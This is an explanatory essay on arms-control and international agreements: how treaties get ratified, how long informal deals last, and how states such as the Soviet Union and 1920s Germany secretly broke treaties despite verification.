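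Getting all 44 governments to ratify is hard even if nearly all of them are willing. If each had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. But the decisions are not independent. Pakistan has long watched what India does, and many analysts think China is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The calculation also overstates the odds because India had announced in June 1996, three months before the treaty opened for signature, that it would not sign. Anyone who read the entry-into-force clause that September could have confidently predicted that the treaty would not be in force ten years later.

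The Chemical Weapons Convention had a different clause, which required ratification by any 65 states. The 65th ratified in October 1996, which set entry into force for the following April. American supporters could then argue that the convention would take effect with or without the United States, and that the country would lose its seat on the body running inspections if it stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. Under the test-ban treaty, no such deadline can arise until every required state has ratified.

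### Why other treaties passed in months

Most major nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow got through the Senate much faster.

| Treaty | Signed | Senate approval | Time taken | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | August 1972 | 10 weeks | October 1972 |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | May 1988 | 5½ months | June 1988 |
| New START | April 2010 | December 2010 | 8½ months | February 2011 |
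| Moscow Treaty (START II's replacement) | May 2002 | March 2003 | 9½ months | June 2003 |
| START I | July 1991 | October 1992 | 14 months | December 1994 |
| START II | January 1993 | January 1996 | 3 years | Never |
| Threshold Test Ban | July 1974 | September 1990 | 16 years | December 1990 |
| SALT II | June 1979 | No vote | – | Never |

The faster treaties also came at tense moments. Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked, less than three weeks before he signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow. When the Senate approved the INF Treaty, the Soviet army was still in Afghanistan, although it had started to leave twelve days earlier. The war that ended SALT II's chances of ratification did not stop the INF Treaty. The most important difference was probably how many senators were already looking for a reason to vote no. In 1979 the number was close to the 34 needed to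 block a treaty, and in 1988 it was very small.

The terms also help explain the difference. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, required the Soviet Union to destroy more of them than the United States did, and let inspectors watch the destruction. SALT II mostly capped the growth of nuclear arsenals, and many senators doubted that the United States could verify Soviet compliance.

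Presidents have also won support for treaties by promising military spending. Perkovich explains in *No Losers* that winning over military leaders and sceptical senators usually takes money for weapons the treaty does not limit. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the administration was using arms talks to "sandbag the Congress" into buying more weapons. For New START, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Such deals make approval more likely, but the treaty may then reduce total armament less than its limits suggest.

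Quick ratification protects a treaty because a long wait gives unrelated crises more time to occur. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year of a crisis serious enough to stop a vote. A treaty that needs six months to ratify has about an 11 percent chance of encountering one, compared with about 67 percent for a treaty that needs five years. SALT II was unlucky by this measure, since Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan only six months after it was signed, barely longer than the INF Treaty took to ratify.

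Supporters of a treaty tend to underestimate how long ratification will take. The Council for a Livable World, which favoured New START, suggested in *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate* (2010) that the Senate could approve the treaty in five to six months if opponents did not try to delay it. Opponents did try, and approval took about 50% longer.

### Approval in Moscow and Beijing

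In the Soviet Union the Communist Party's Politburo decided whether to ratify a treaty, and the legislature's presidium confirmed the decision. In today's Russia a treaty needs a majority of the Duma's 450 members, then the upper house's approval and the president's signature. The formal rules are much the same as when the Duma held up START II in the late 1990s, but at that time the Communists were the largest party in the Duma and the president was weak. Putin's supporters have now controlled the chamber for more than twenty years.

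Russia's parliament has approved treaties and abandoned them equally quickly. Both houses agreed to extend New START in January 2021, a day after Putin asked them to. In February 2023 they approved suspending Russia's participation, a day after Putin announced the suspension. That October, Putin suggested revoking ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty to match the American position. The Duma voted 415 to 0 for revocation within two weeks, and it became law on 2 November, four weeks after Putin first raised it.

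The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but in practice the Communist Party's leaders first decide whether it should. The committee does not appear to have ever voted down a treaty that the government wanted, but the leadership can delay a vote indefinitely. The government said in 2000 that it had sent the test ban treaty to the legislature, which has still not voted on it. China also signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has never ratified it. When a treaty stalls in China, the leadership almost certainly does not yet want to be bound by it, whereas in the United States the president may want a treaty but be unable to get it ratified.

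A forecaster therefore learns little from approval in Moscow or Beijing beyond what the leader's signature has already shown. As a hypothetical example, suppose the US Senate approves 80 percent of the agreements that would later hold and 40 percent of those that would fail. If the odds that an agreement will hold are even before the vote, Senate approval raises them to two to one. If a legislature approves 99 percent of both groups, its approval leaves the odds unchanged.

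A leader who needs nobody's approval may still have good reasons to comply, so Russia or China will not necessarily cheat. But if those reasons change, few people at home can object. Perkovich suggests that states without competing parties, independent organisations or free media may find cheating less risky than democracies do. Perkovich adds that the United States has tended to withdraw from agreements, while Russia has tended to cheat. Demanding approval rules did not prevent the United States from withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had passed by 88 to 2.

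### What an unratified treaty is worth

SALT II affected both countries' forces even though it was never ratified. In 1980 Carter said that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar promise. Reagan had opposed the treaty but kept the policy in 1982.

The clearest evidence that SALT II changed American conduct is Reagan's 1985 order to dismantle an older missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, as a new one came into service. He gave the order to stay within the treaty's combined limit of 1,320 on launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and bombers carrying cruise missiles. Two more submarines followed in 1986, though Reagan said those were due for retirement anyway.

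Soviet conduct is harder to interpret. According to Reagan's 1986 statement, Soviet forces had grown to within a few launchers of two of the treaty's other ceilings, 820 for multiple-warhead missiles on land and 1,200 for those on land and at sea combined. Reagan cited this as proof that the treaty permitted a build-up, which it did. But a government that took the ceilings seriously would also stop just below them. However, Soviet negotiators may have asked for ceilings that already suited their plans.

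The Soviet Union did not make the reductions that SALT II would have required. It had declared 2,504 missile launchers and bombers at signature, and the treaty would have cut the total to 2,250 by the end of 1981, but without ratification the cut never took effect. Washington also accused Moscow of deploying a forbidden second new missile type, the SS-25. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reported in June 1985 that the Soviet government insisted the missile was a permitted upgrade of an old one.

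The United States exceeded the SALT II limit on 28 November 1986, when its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles landed at a base in Texas. It had abided by the treaty for seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if both countries had ratified it, so they kept to most of its ceilings for almost eleven months longer than ratification would have required.

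The Threshold Test Ban Treaty fared even better. Both governments announced in 1976 that they would observe its 150-kiloton limit until ratification, which came fourteen years later. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* records that they also agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, since nobody can predict the exact force of a nuclear explosion. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, concluded that the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance.

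The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty has the ratifications it needs to enter into force. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and inspectors have no right to visit the site. American officials have made similar accusations against Russia. China and Russia both deny testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Donald Trump ordered American tests "on an equal basis" in October 2025, but the Council on Foreign Relations found that none had taken place by September 2026.

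These treaties are a favourable sample of unratified agreements, because people remember SALT II partly for how long the two countries observed it. The restraints they imposed were also fairly easy to accept: a ceiling near existing plans, a cap on the largest tests, and a ban on tests that the main nuclear powers had mostly stopped by 1996. START II required Russia to destroy its most important missiles, and Russia kept many of them. An unratified limit can hold for years if both countries find it acceptable and each can see roughly what the other is doing, but a government probably won't scrap weapons it still wants because of a treaty that was never ratified.

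## Agreements made without ratification

A US president who cannot count on 67 senators to approve a treaty can usually make an executive agreement or a political commitment instead. Both are quick to conclude, but a later president can often end them just as quickly, and the other government knows this when it makes the deal.

### Why presidents avoid the Senate

Between 1946 and 1999 the United States concluded 912 treaties and 14,582 executive agreements, so 94 percent of its binding agreements did not go through the Senate as treaties. These totals are sums of the yearly figures in a study the Congressional Research Service prepared for the U.S. Senate in 2001, and they include some agreements that never took effect. The share stayed about as high under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, at 95 percent according to Peake's figure, cited by Roll Call.

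The 94 percent figure is weak evidence that presidents bypass Congress on important matters. Of the agreements made between 1946 and 1972, 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 percent on an earlier treaty and only 5.5 percent on the president's powers alone. Most dealt with routine business, and the Senate could not have handled several hundred of them a year. But some replaced a treaty that had failed. After the Senate rejected a 1932 treaty with Canada on the St Lawrence waterway, Congress later approved the project through ordinary legislation.

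These totals leave out political commitments. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) compiles more than 3,000 nonbinding American agreements from the previous three decades. Over the same period, presidents sent the Senate fewer treaties, from about 23 a year under Bill Clinton to five a year under Barack Obama and a total of three in Joe Biden's first two years.

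Nonbinding political commitments attract presidents because the executive branch claims the power to make them on almost any subject, while most commentators think sole executive agreements can cover only a few matters, such as settling claims against foreign governments. Political commitments were also easier to keep quiet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the 1972 Case-Zablocki Act required presidents to report executive agreements but did not cover nonbinding agreements until September 2023. It now covers those likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, except those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

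Presidents who skip ratification give up credibility, because their word doesn't show the other government how much support a deal has in both parties, as a Senate vote would. In 1919, Secretary of State Robert Lansing told senators that an agreement with Japan would last only "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue that policy." Foreign leaders consider this too. When George W. Bush proposed an informal deal on nuclear cuts, Vladimir Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to commit the United States more firmly. The Senate also wanted a treaty, and the two countries ended up with the Moscow Treaty.

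### Whether treaties last longer

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) tests whether an agreement's form affects how long it lasts. It compares treaties that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 with congressional-executive agreements, which rest on legislation, from the same period.

The State Department regularly publishes a list of the agreements it considers in force. Nyarko recorded when each agreement dropped off the list, then used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live under different treatments. The method estimates the chance that an agreement in force one year will be gone the next. It can also include agreements that were still in force in 2012, since they had lasted at least that long.

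Treaties lasted longer, even after Nyarko allowed for differences such as which president had signed the agreement and how united each party was in Congress. This contradicts the scholar Oona Hathaway's argument that presidents would find it harder to leave a congressional-executive agreement than a treaty.

An agreement can drop off the list without having failed. START I expired on schedule in December 2009, after both countries had made the cuts it required, but the method records its ending the same way as if one of them had withdrawn. Koremenos (2019) objects that an agreement's duration does not measure how serious the commitment was. Two governments may want a firm commitment for only five years.

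Presidents also choose the form of an agreement, which makes it hard to tell whether the form affects how long the agreement lasts. Swaine asks in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* why anyone would use the harder treaty process when a near substitute exists. If presidents reserve treaties for agreements they already expect to last, treaties will last longer than other agreements even if the Senate's vote does nothing to make them durable.

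Treaties can survive at a higher rate than executive agreements even if an agreement's form has no effect, because the two forms may be used for different subjects. For example, say that 90 percent of extradition agreements and 30 percent of food-aid agreements survive for twenty years in either form. If extradition accounts for four in five treaties and one in five executive agreements, and food aid for the rest, 78 percent of the treaties will survive but only 42 percent of the executive agreements. Controlling for subject would remove that gap, but it would not remove a gap caused by presidents sending the Senate the extradition agreements they care about most.

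Forecasters can use the pattern that treaties last longer without knowing its cause, but it may have weakened. When presidents sent the Senate 23 treaties a year, choosing another form suggested that the president considered the deal temporary or minor. Now it may only mean that the president could not get 67 votes. Nyarko's study also leaves out political commitments, so it provides no survival rate for deals like the one with Iran.

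### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, formally called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years and would enrich uranium with no more than about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years.

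Nobody signed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Weybrecht (2015), in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, quotes the department telling a congressman that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. Iran insisted that it was binding. Ukraine and the United States have similarly disagreed about whether the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 security assurances Ukraine received for giving up Soviet nuclear weapons, is binding. A UN Security Council resolution endorsed the Iran deal and ended international sanctions, but did not require the United States to lift its own.

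Obama could carry out the American side of the deal without new legislation because Congress had already given presidents the power to waive sanctions on Iran. As Weybrecht points out, a later president could use the same discretion to restore the sanctions. Congress passed a law requiring Obama to submit any agreement with Iran, binding or not, for review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Majorities in both houses then opposed the deal but could not stop it.

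In March 2015, four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton sent an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen." Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, replied that revoking one would violate international law. Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) argues that the department's letter settled the legal question in the senators' favour.

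Iran largely kept its side of the deal while the United States was in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, repeatedly reported that Iran was within its limits on enrichment and enriched uranium. In 2016 Iran twice exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors use. Each time the excess was less than a tonne, and Iran then shipped it abroad.

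Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then exceeded the limit on its enriched uranium stockpile in July 2019. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons.

Biden tried to revive the Iran nuclear deal, but Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, and he had no way to give one. According to Roll Call, 49 of the 50 Republican senators essentially promised in 2022 that the next Republican president would leave any renewed deal. The talks failed. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September, and Iran declared the deal over in October. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February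 2026.

Making the Iran deal a treaty would not have stopped Trump from leaving it. In 2019 he withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved almost unanimously. A Senate vote on the Iran deal might have mattered more than its legal form, because approval in 2015 would have required at least 21 Republican senators, and a Republican president would have found it harder to abandon a deal they had backed. But Obama had no prospect of winning over that many, so without an informal deal there would probably have been no deal at all.

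The State Department argued in its letter that the deal's success would depend on inspections and the American ability to reimpose sanctions, not on whether the deal was legally binding. That was a reasonable answer to the fear that Iran would cheat, but it did not address the risk that the United States would leave. Iran's main protection against an American withdrawal was its ability to resume enrichment.

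An observer in July 2015 could have estimated that risk. Several Republican presidential candidates had promised to repudiate the deal. If a Republican had an even chance of winning in 2016, and a 60 percent chance of leaving the deal if elected, the risk of an American exit in the next term was 30 percent. The centrifuge limits had to last through three presidential elections. With a 30 percent risk at each, the chance that the limits would survive all three was 0.7³, or about 34 percent, before counting any risk that Iran would cheat.

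### The Phase One trade deal

The United States and China signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020 as a truce in the trade war Trump had begun in 2018. It was a binding executive agreement, which Congress never voted on. Most of it concerned Chinese rules on matters such as intellectual property and food imports, but the headline promise was that China would buy $200 billion more of certain American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels, according to *US-China phase one tracker* (Bown, 2021).

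Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, kept the most widely used count of what China bought. The Cattle Range's *China bought none of the $200 billion it promised from the U.S* (2022) gives the totals:

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Commitment for 2020 | $227.9 billion |
| Commitment for 2021 | $274.5 billion |
| Two-year commitment | $502.4 billion |
| Actual US exports over the two years | $288.8 billion |

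China bought about 57 percent of what it had promised. That figure overstates the result, because $302.4 billion of the commitment only required China to keep buying at the 2017 level for two years. China fell $13.6 billion short of that amount, so it bought none of the additional $200 billion. It did best in agriculture, where purchases reached 83 percent of the commitment, according to Mullen in *US-China trade deal a ‘historic failure’*.

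The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. The agreement took effect on 14 February 2020, as the Chinese economy was shutting down, and travel and tourism, which count as service exports, collapsed. Regulators had also grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, one of the most valuable products China might have bought. But Bown told Fortune (2020) that the target had been "a bit too aspirational" from the start. Tariffs also worked against the target. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s trade deal with China turned out to be a huge, costly bust* (2022) notes that most of them stayed in place on both sides, so the two governments were still taxing much of the trade they had promised to increase.

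China did better on promises that its officials could carry out themselves. The Trump administration said that by October 2020 China had implemented at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on agriculture, such as approving American meat plants. A government can more easily order an inspector to accept a certificate than make thousands of companies buy goods they do not need.

The dispute clause gave China little reason to try harder. Complaints went to increasingly senior officials, ending with the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice-premier, and no outside body could decide who was right. If talks failed, the complaining side could impose a proportionate penalty, and the other side was not supposed to retaliate. If the other side thought the penalty was imposed in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the agreement on 60 days' notice.

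The United States could therefore punish missed purchases, but the obvious penalty was another tariff. The country already taxed about two-thirds of its imports from China, and a new tariff would have raised costs for American importers and risked ending the truce. Neither Trump nor Biden used the clause to penalise China for the shortfall. In October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended, Trump's second administration opened an investigation into whether China had kept the agreement.

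### The promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies, or knowingly support such hacking, to steal trade secrets for its own firms. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments. Each side announced it separately, the White House in a fact sheet. Bradley and colleagues found in 2023 that the underlying text was still undisclosed.

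Chinese intrusions did fall. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a count of network break-ins by 72 groups it believed were working from China. The number dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016.

The decline began in mid-2014, though, more than a year before the promise. Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time and bringing their hackers under tighter control. The United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions just before the 2015 summit. Those pressures may have produced both the decline and the promise.

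FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, and some Chinese hacking was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more skilled. They may have been hiding better, and later investigations did find some intrusions that nobody had counted at the time. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men linked to the ministry over a hacking campaign that had begun by 2014 and continued after the promise. The campaign targeted companies that run other firms' computer systems.

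By then American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its commitments. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November 2018 that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, which China denied. The trade war had started earlier that year, so Beijing had less to gain from good relations, although some of the hacking in the indictment took place before the trade war.

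The promise probably did little to cause the initial fall in commercial hacking, but may have helped keep it low for a year or two. The evidence even for this is thin, because no inspectors checked compliance and the two governments had not agreed on how to measure it.

### Reversal and non-performance

The Iran deal failed because a new American president rejected it. The hacking promise and Phase One failed while the Chinese leader who had made them was still in power, and new American presidents didn't repudiate them either. Trump's administration reaffirmed the hacking promise in October 2017, and Biden kept Phase One.

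| Agreement | Form | How it failed | Leader at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | The United States left in 2018 | Trump, who had opposed it |
| Phase One purchases | Executive agreement | China missed the targets for 2020 and 2021 | Xi, who had approved it |
| Promise on commercial hacking | Political commitment | China was breaking it by 2018, according to the United States | Xi, who had made it |

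Senate approval might have helped with the Iran deal, but it would not have made Chinese companies buy more soybeans or stopped Chinese hackers. A forecaster should therefore estimate the risk that a later president reverses a deal separately from the risk that the other country doesn't comply. Reversal is most likely when a new president takes office, especially one from the other party, and opponents often announce years ahead that they intend to reverse a deal. A new president will inherit Trump's informal deals, including the 2026 understandings with China on AI, in January 2029.

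A government can fail to carry out an agreement from the first day. The clues are in the terms, which show whether the government can deliver what it promised, whether the other side can see the result, and what the other side could do about a failure. China's purchases under the Phase One deal were easy to count, but the target was unrealistic and the penalty was unattractive to impose. Bown found that China ended the first year more than 40 percent short of its goal for goods.

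### When an informal deal is enough

An informal deal can be a better choice than a treaty that is unlikely to be ratified. Suppose a treaty has a 30 percent chance of passing the Senate and, if it passes, a 90 percent chance of lasting eight years. It then has a 27 percent chance of being in force after eight years. An informal deal that takes effect immediately and has a 50 percent chance of lasting that long is more likely to still be in force, even though it is much less durable once made. Even if it fails after three years, both countries will have shown restraint until then.

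Governments can also change an informal deal without sending it back to a legislature. Bradley and colleagues report that the Defense Department signs a binding agreement with an ally on matters such as liability and property rights, then adds nonbinding documents for particular projects. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency told them that nonbinding agreements were preferable because Congress might cut a project's funding.

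Legal force matters least when neither side gains by breaking the deal. Two aviation agencies that want compatible safety rules have little reason to cheat, but a country that has agreed to an arms limit may gain by exceeding it if the other side does not.

Rivals sometimes use an informal agreement to find out whether a larger one is possible. A Justice Department official called nonbinding agreements "trust-building exercises" and said the department tended to use them with countries such as China and Russia, where the relationship was less developed. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, a nonbinding statement by the United States and China, helped lead to full diplomatic relations in 1979.

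New presidents sometimes keep informal deals they inherit. Trump's administration made a nonbinding agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw American forces from Afghanistan by May 2021. Biden, from the other party, moved the date to 31 August but still withdrew. He later said that if the United States had stayed past August, the Taliban would probably have attacked American troops. Trump faced much milder immediate consequences when he left the Iran deal, since Iran waited a year before it exceeded the main limits.

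## Secret violation and the limits of verification

A government can stay in an arms treaty and secretly break it. If nobody finds out, it gets the forbidden weapons while its rival keeps to the limits.

A government can cheat by working at a site that outsiders don't know about, passing the work off as something the treaty allows, or moving it to a country where inspectors have no right to go. The Soviet Union hid its germ-weapons programme mainly behind civilian laboratories. Germany in the 1920s disguised arms production at home and tested banned weapons in Soviet Russia.

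### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The treaty therefore allows a laboratory to grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and an outsider may be unable to tell which it is doing.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that the negotiators left them out because Moscow would not have accepted inspections intrusive enough to work. Washington also saw little need for them. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States had announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. American officials thought germ weapons had little military value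 and assumed that the Soviet Union would have few reasons to cheat.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders decided to build a new generation of germ weapons at about the time the Biological Weapons Convention was being negotiated. They planned to use genetic engineering to create strains better suited to war than natural ones. They may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a US disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme.

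From the mid-1970s much of the Soviet work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The cover was plausible because drug companies use much of the same equipment. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants working under civilian cover, in Biopreparat and elsewhere, as well as five military facilities. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

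In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a declassified paper from a file dated March 1980, shows that an interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the facility still had an active germ-weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to germ-weapon stocks but did not think the evidence showed current production.

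The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. The National Security Archive recounts that Meselson doubted the agencies' explanation and their sources, mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. After the Soviet collapse, he led a team that went to the city and worked out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) shows that most of them lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Livestock died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown from the north shortly before the outbreak. These findings settled the question, but for more than a decade only the Soviet government could have collected the data.

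The rest of the programme came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the network. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet documents to trace Moscow's response. In January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the ministry dropped the idea a day later. The British and American ambassadors protested in May. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still working from talking points that read, "We have no biological weapons."

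British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious, but the Soviet government admitted nothing. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention and ordered it to stop. Zilinskas writes that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have since gone back to calling it purely defensive. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports considerable uncertainty about whether Russia ever fully dismantled the programme it inherited.

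Biopreparat had operated for about fifteen years when Pasechnik defected. A secret programme can last that long without extraordinary luck. If it has a 5 percent chance each year of losing someone who knows enough to expose it, it has a 46 percent chance of going fifteen years without such a loss.

### Germany in the 1920s

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Unlike the germ-weapons convention, the treaty provided for inspectors. An Allied control commission worked inside Germany from 1920 until January 1927 and oversaw the destruction of most of the old army's heavy weapons.

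The inspectors found factories harder to judge than guns. They had about 7,000 to check, and many could make both civilian and military goods. The commission told its officers to separate general machinery from machinery built for war, but the same lathe could often do either job. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster's finding that one firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. The Allies left much of Germany's machinery in place, partly because Germany argued that it needed the factories to pay reparations. Inspectors had to keep returning unannounced to see whether the factories had switched to arms.

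The commission had no authority outside Germany, so the German army took its most sensitive work to Soviet Russia. It trained pilots at Lipetsk from 1925 and tank officers at Kama, near Kazan, from the end of the decade. Zilinskas reports that German and Soviet units trained together with conventional and chemical weapons at Tomka, near the Volga. The sites were small, and Lipetsk trained a few hundred airmen at most, but they gave Germany experienced instructors and tested designs, which it used when Hitler began large-scale rearmament.

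Allied governments knew that Germany was cheating, though perhaps not how much it was cheating. In January 1925 they delayed withdrawing their troops from the Cologne area because of German breaches. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported that the German army was working with Soviet Russia on aircraft and ammunition. Nine days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspectors by the end of January 1927. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, described the Soviet arrangements in the German parliament, and the government fell the next day. The inspectors still left on schedule, and the sites in Russia stayed open until 1933.

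It is less clear what Allied governments knew about Lipetsk, Kama and Tomka individually. But they withdrew the inspectors after newspapers had revealed that Germany was using Soviet territory to evade the treaty.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspections can help detect secret cheating and let a state prove its compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom accept them because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack the base.

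Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. In each period the monitoring state either offers a settlement of their dispute or takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in arming, which may fail. Without a deal, that state tries to arm, and both sides bear the cost of its attempt or of the monitoring state's response. A deal saves those costs, and the monitoring state can use the savings to reward compliance until it detects cheating.

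Suppose the reward is worth 10 to the potential cheater. An attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 20 percent chance of success, and success is worth 25 more than getting caught. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 25 − 1 = 4. The cheater loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the other side detects it. If the chance of detection is *d*, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8*d*) × 10, which is at least 4 when *d* is 25 percent or more. If success is worth 45 instead of 25, *d* has to be at least 75 percent. (The model also discounts future gains, which this example ignores.)

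Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies already provide a 40 percent chance of detection, the two states can make a deal without inspections in the 25 percent case, but they need inspectors in the 75 percent case. Inspectors also collect militarily useful information, and at some point the monitoring state would gain more by using it in a war or an arms race than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that monitoring must stay below that point. If that point is a 60 percent chance of detection, no level of inspection meets both requirements in the 75 percent case, and there is no deal.

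Without this trade-off, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would reveal any cheating at once, so the other side could respond just as it would have without a deal and would risk nothing by signing.

The model also implies that a state may refuse inspectors even if it has no violation to hide. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, a state stays closed to inspectors only to protect its position in a possible conflict, since its rival already assumes it is arming. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

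### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to confirm that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed access to it, but it also protected Saddam's life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

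Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". The naval treaties therefore needed no inspections. Limits on soldiers and aircraft would have needed them, because a country could call up trained reservists or convert civilian aircraft factories. France insisted on inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found its military stocks dangerously low, and France might then have stopped trusting the British promise to defend it against Germany.

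Coe and Vaynman cite British and French records as evidence that the Allied inspections in Germany had worked, and conclude that enough transparency was technically possible. That seems too generous, because the inspectors could count soldiers and destroy guns but struggled to tell what factories were for and had no access to Soviet Russia. A state with a friendly neighbour may cheat even if inspectors can go anywhere inside its borders.

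During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly set limits on what they could count by satellite. Satellites were not enough to verify the INF Treaty, because the intermediate-range missiles it covered sat on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets, and the two sides settled for narrower ones. At one Soviet missile plant, American monitors used a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones.

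*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that better satellites make agreements easier because nobody has to consent to them, but that a better tool for use inside the other country may make agreement harder unless its owner can show exactly what it records. Showing that may reveal how the tool works.

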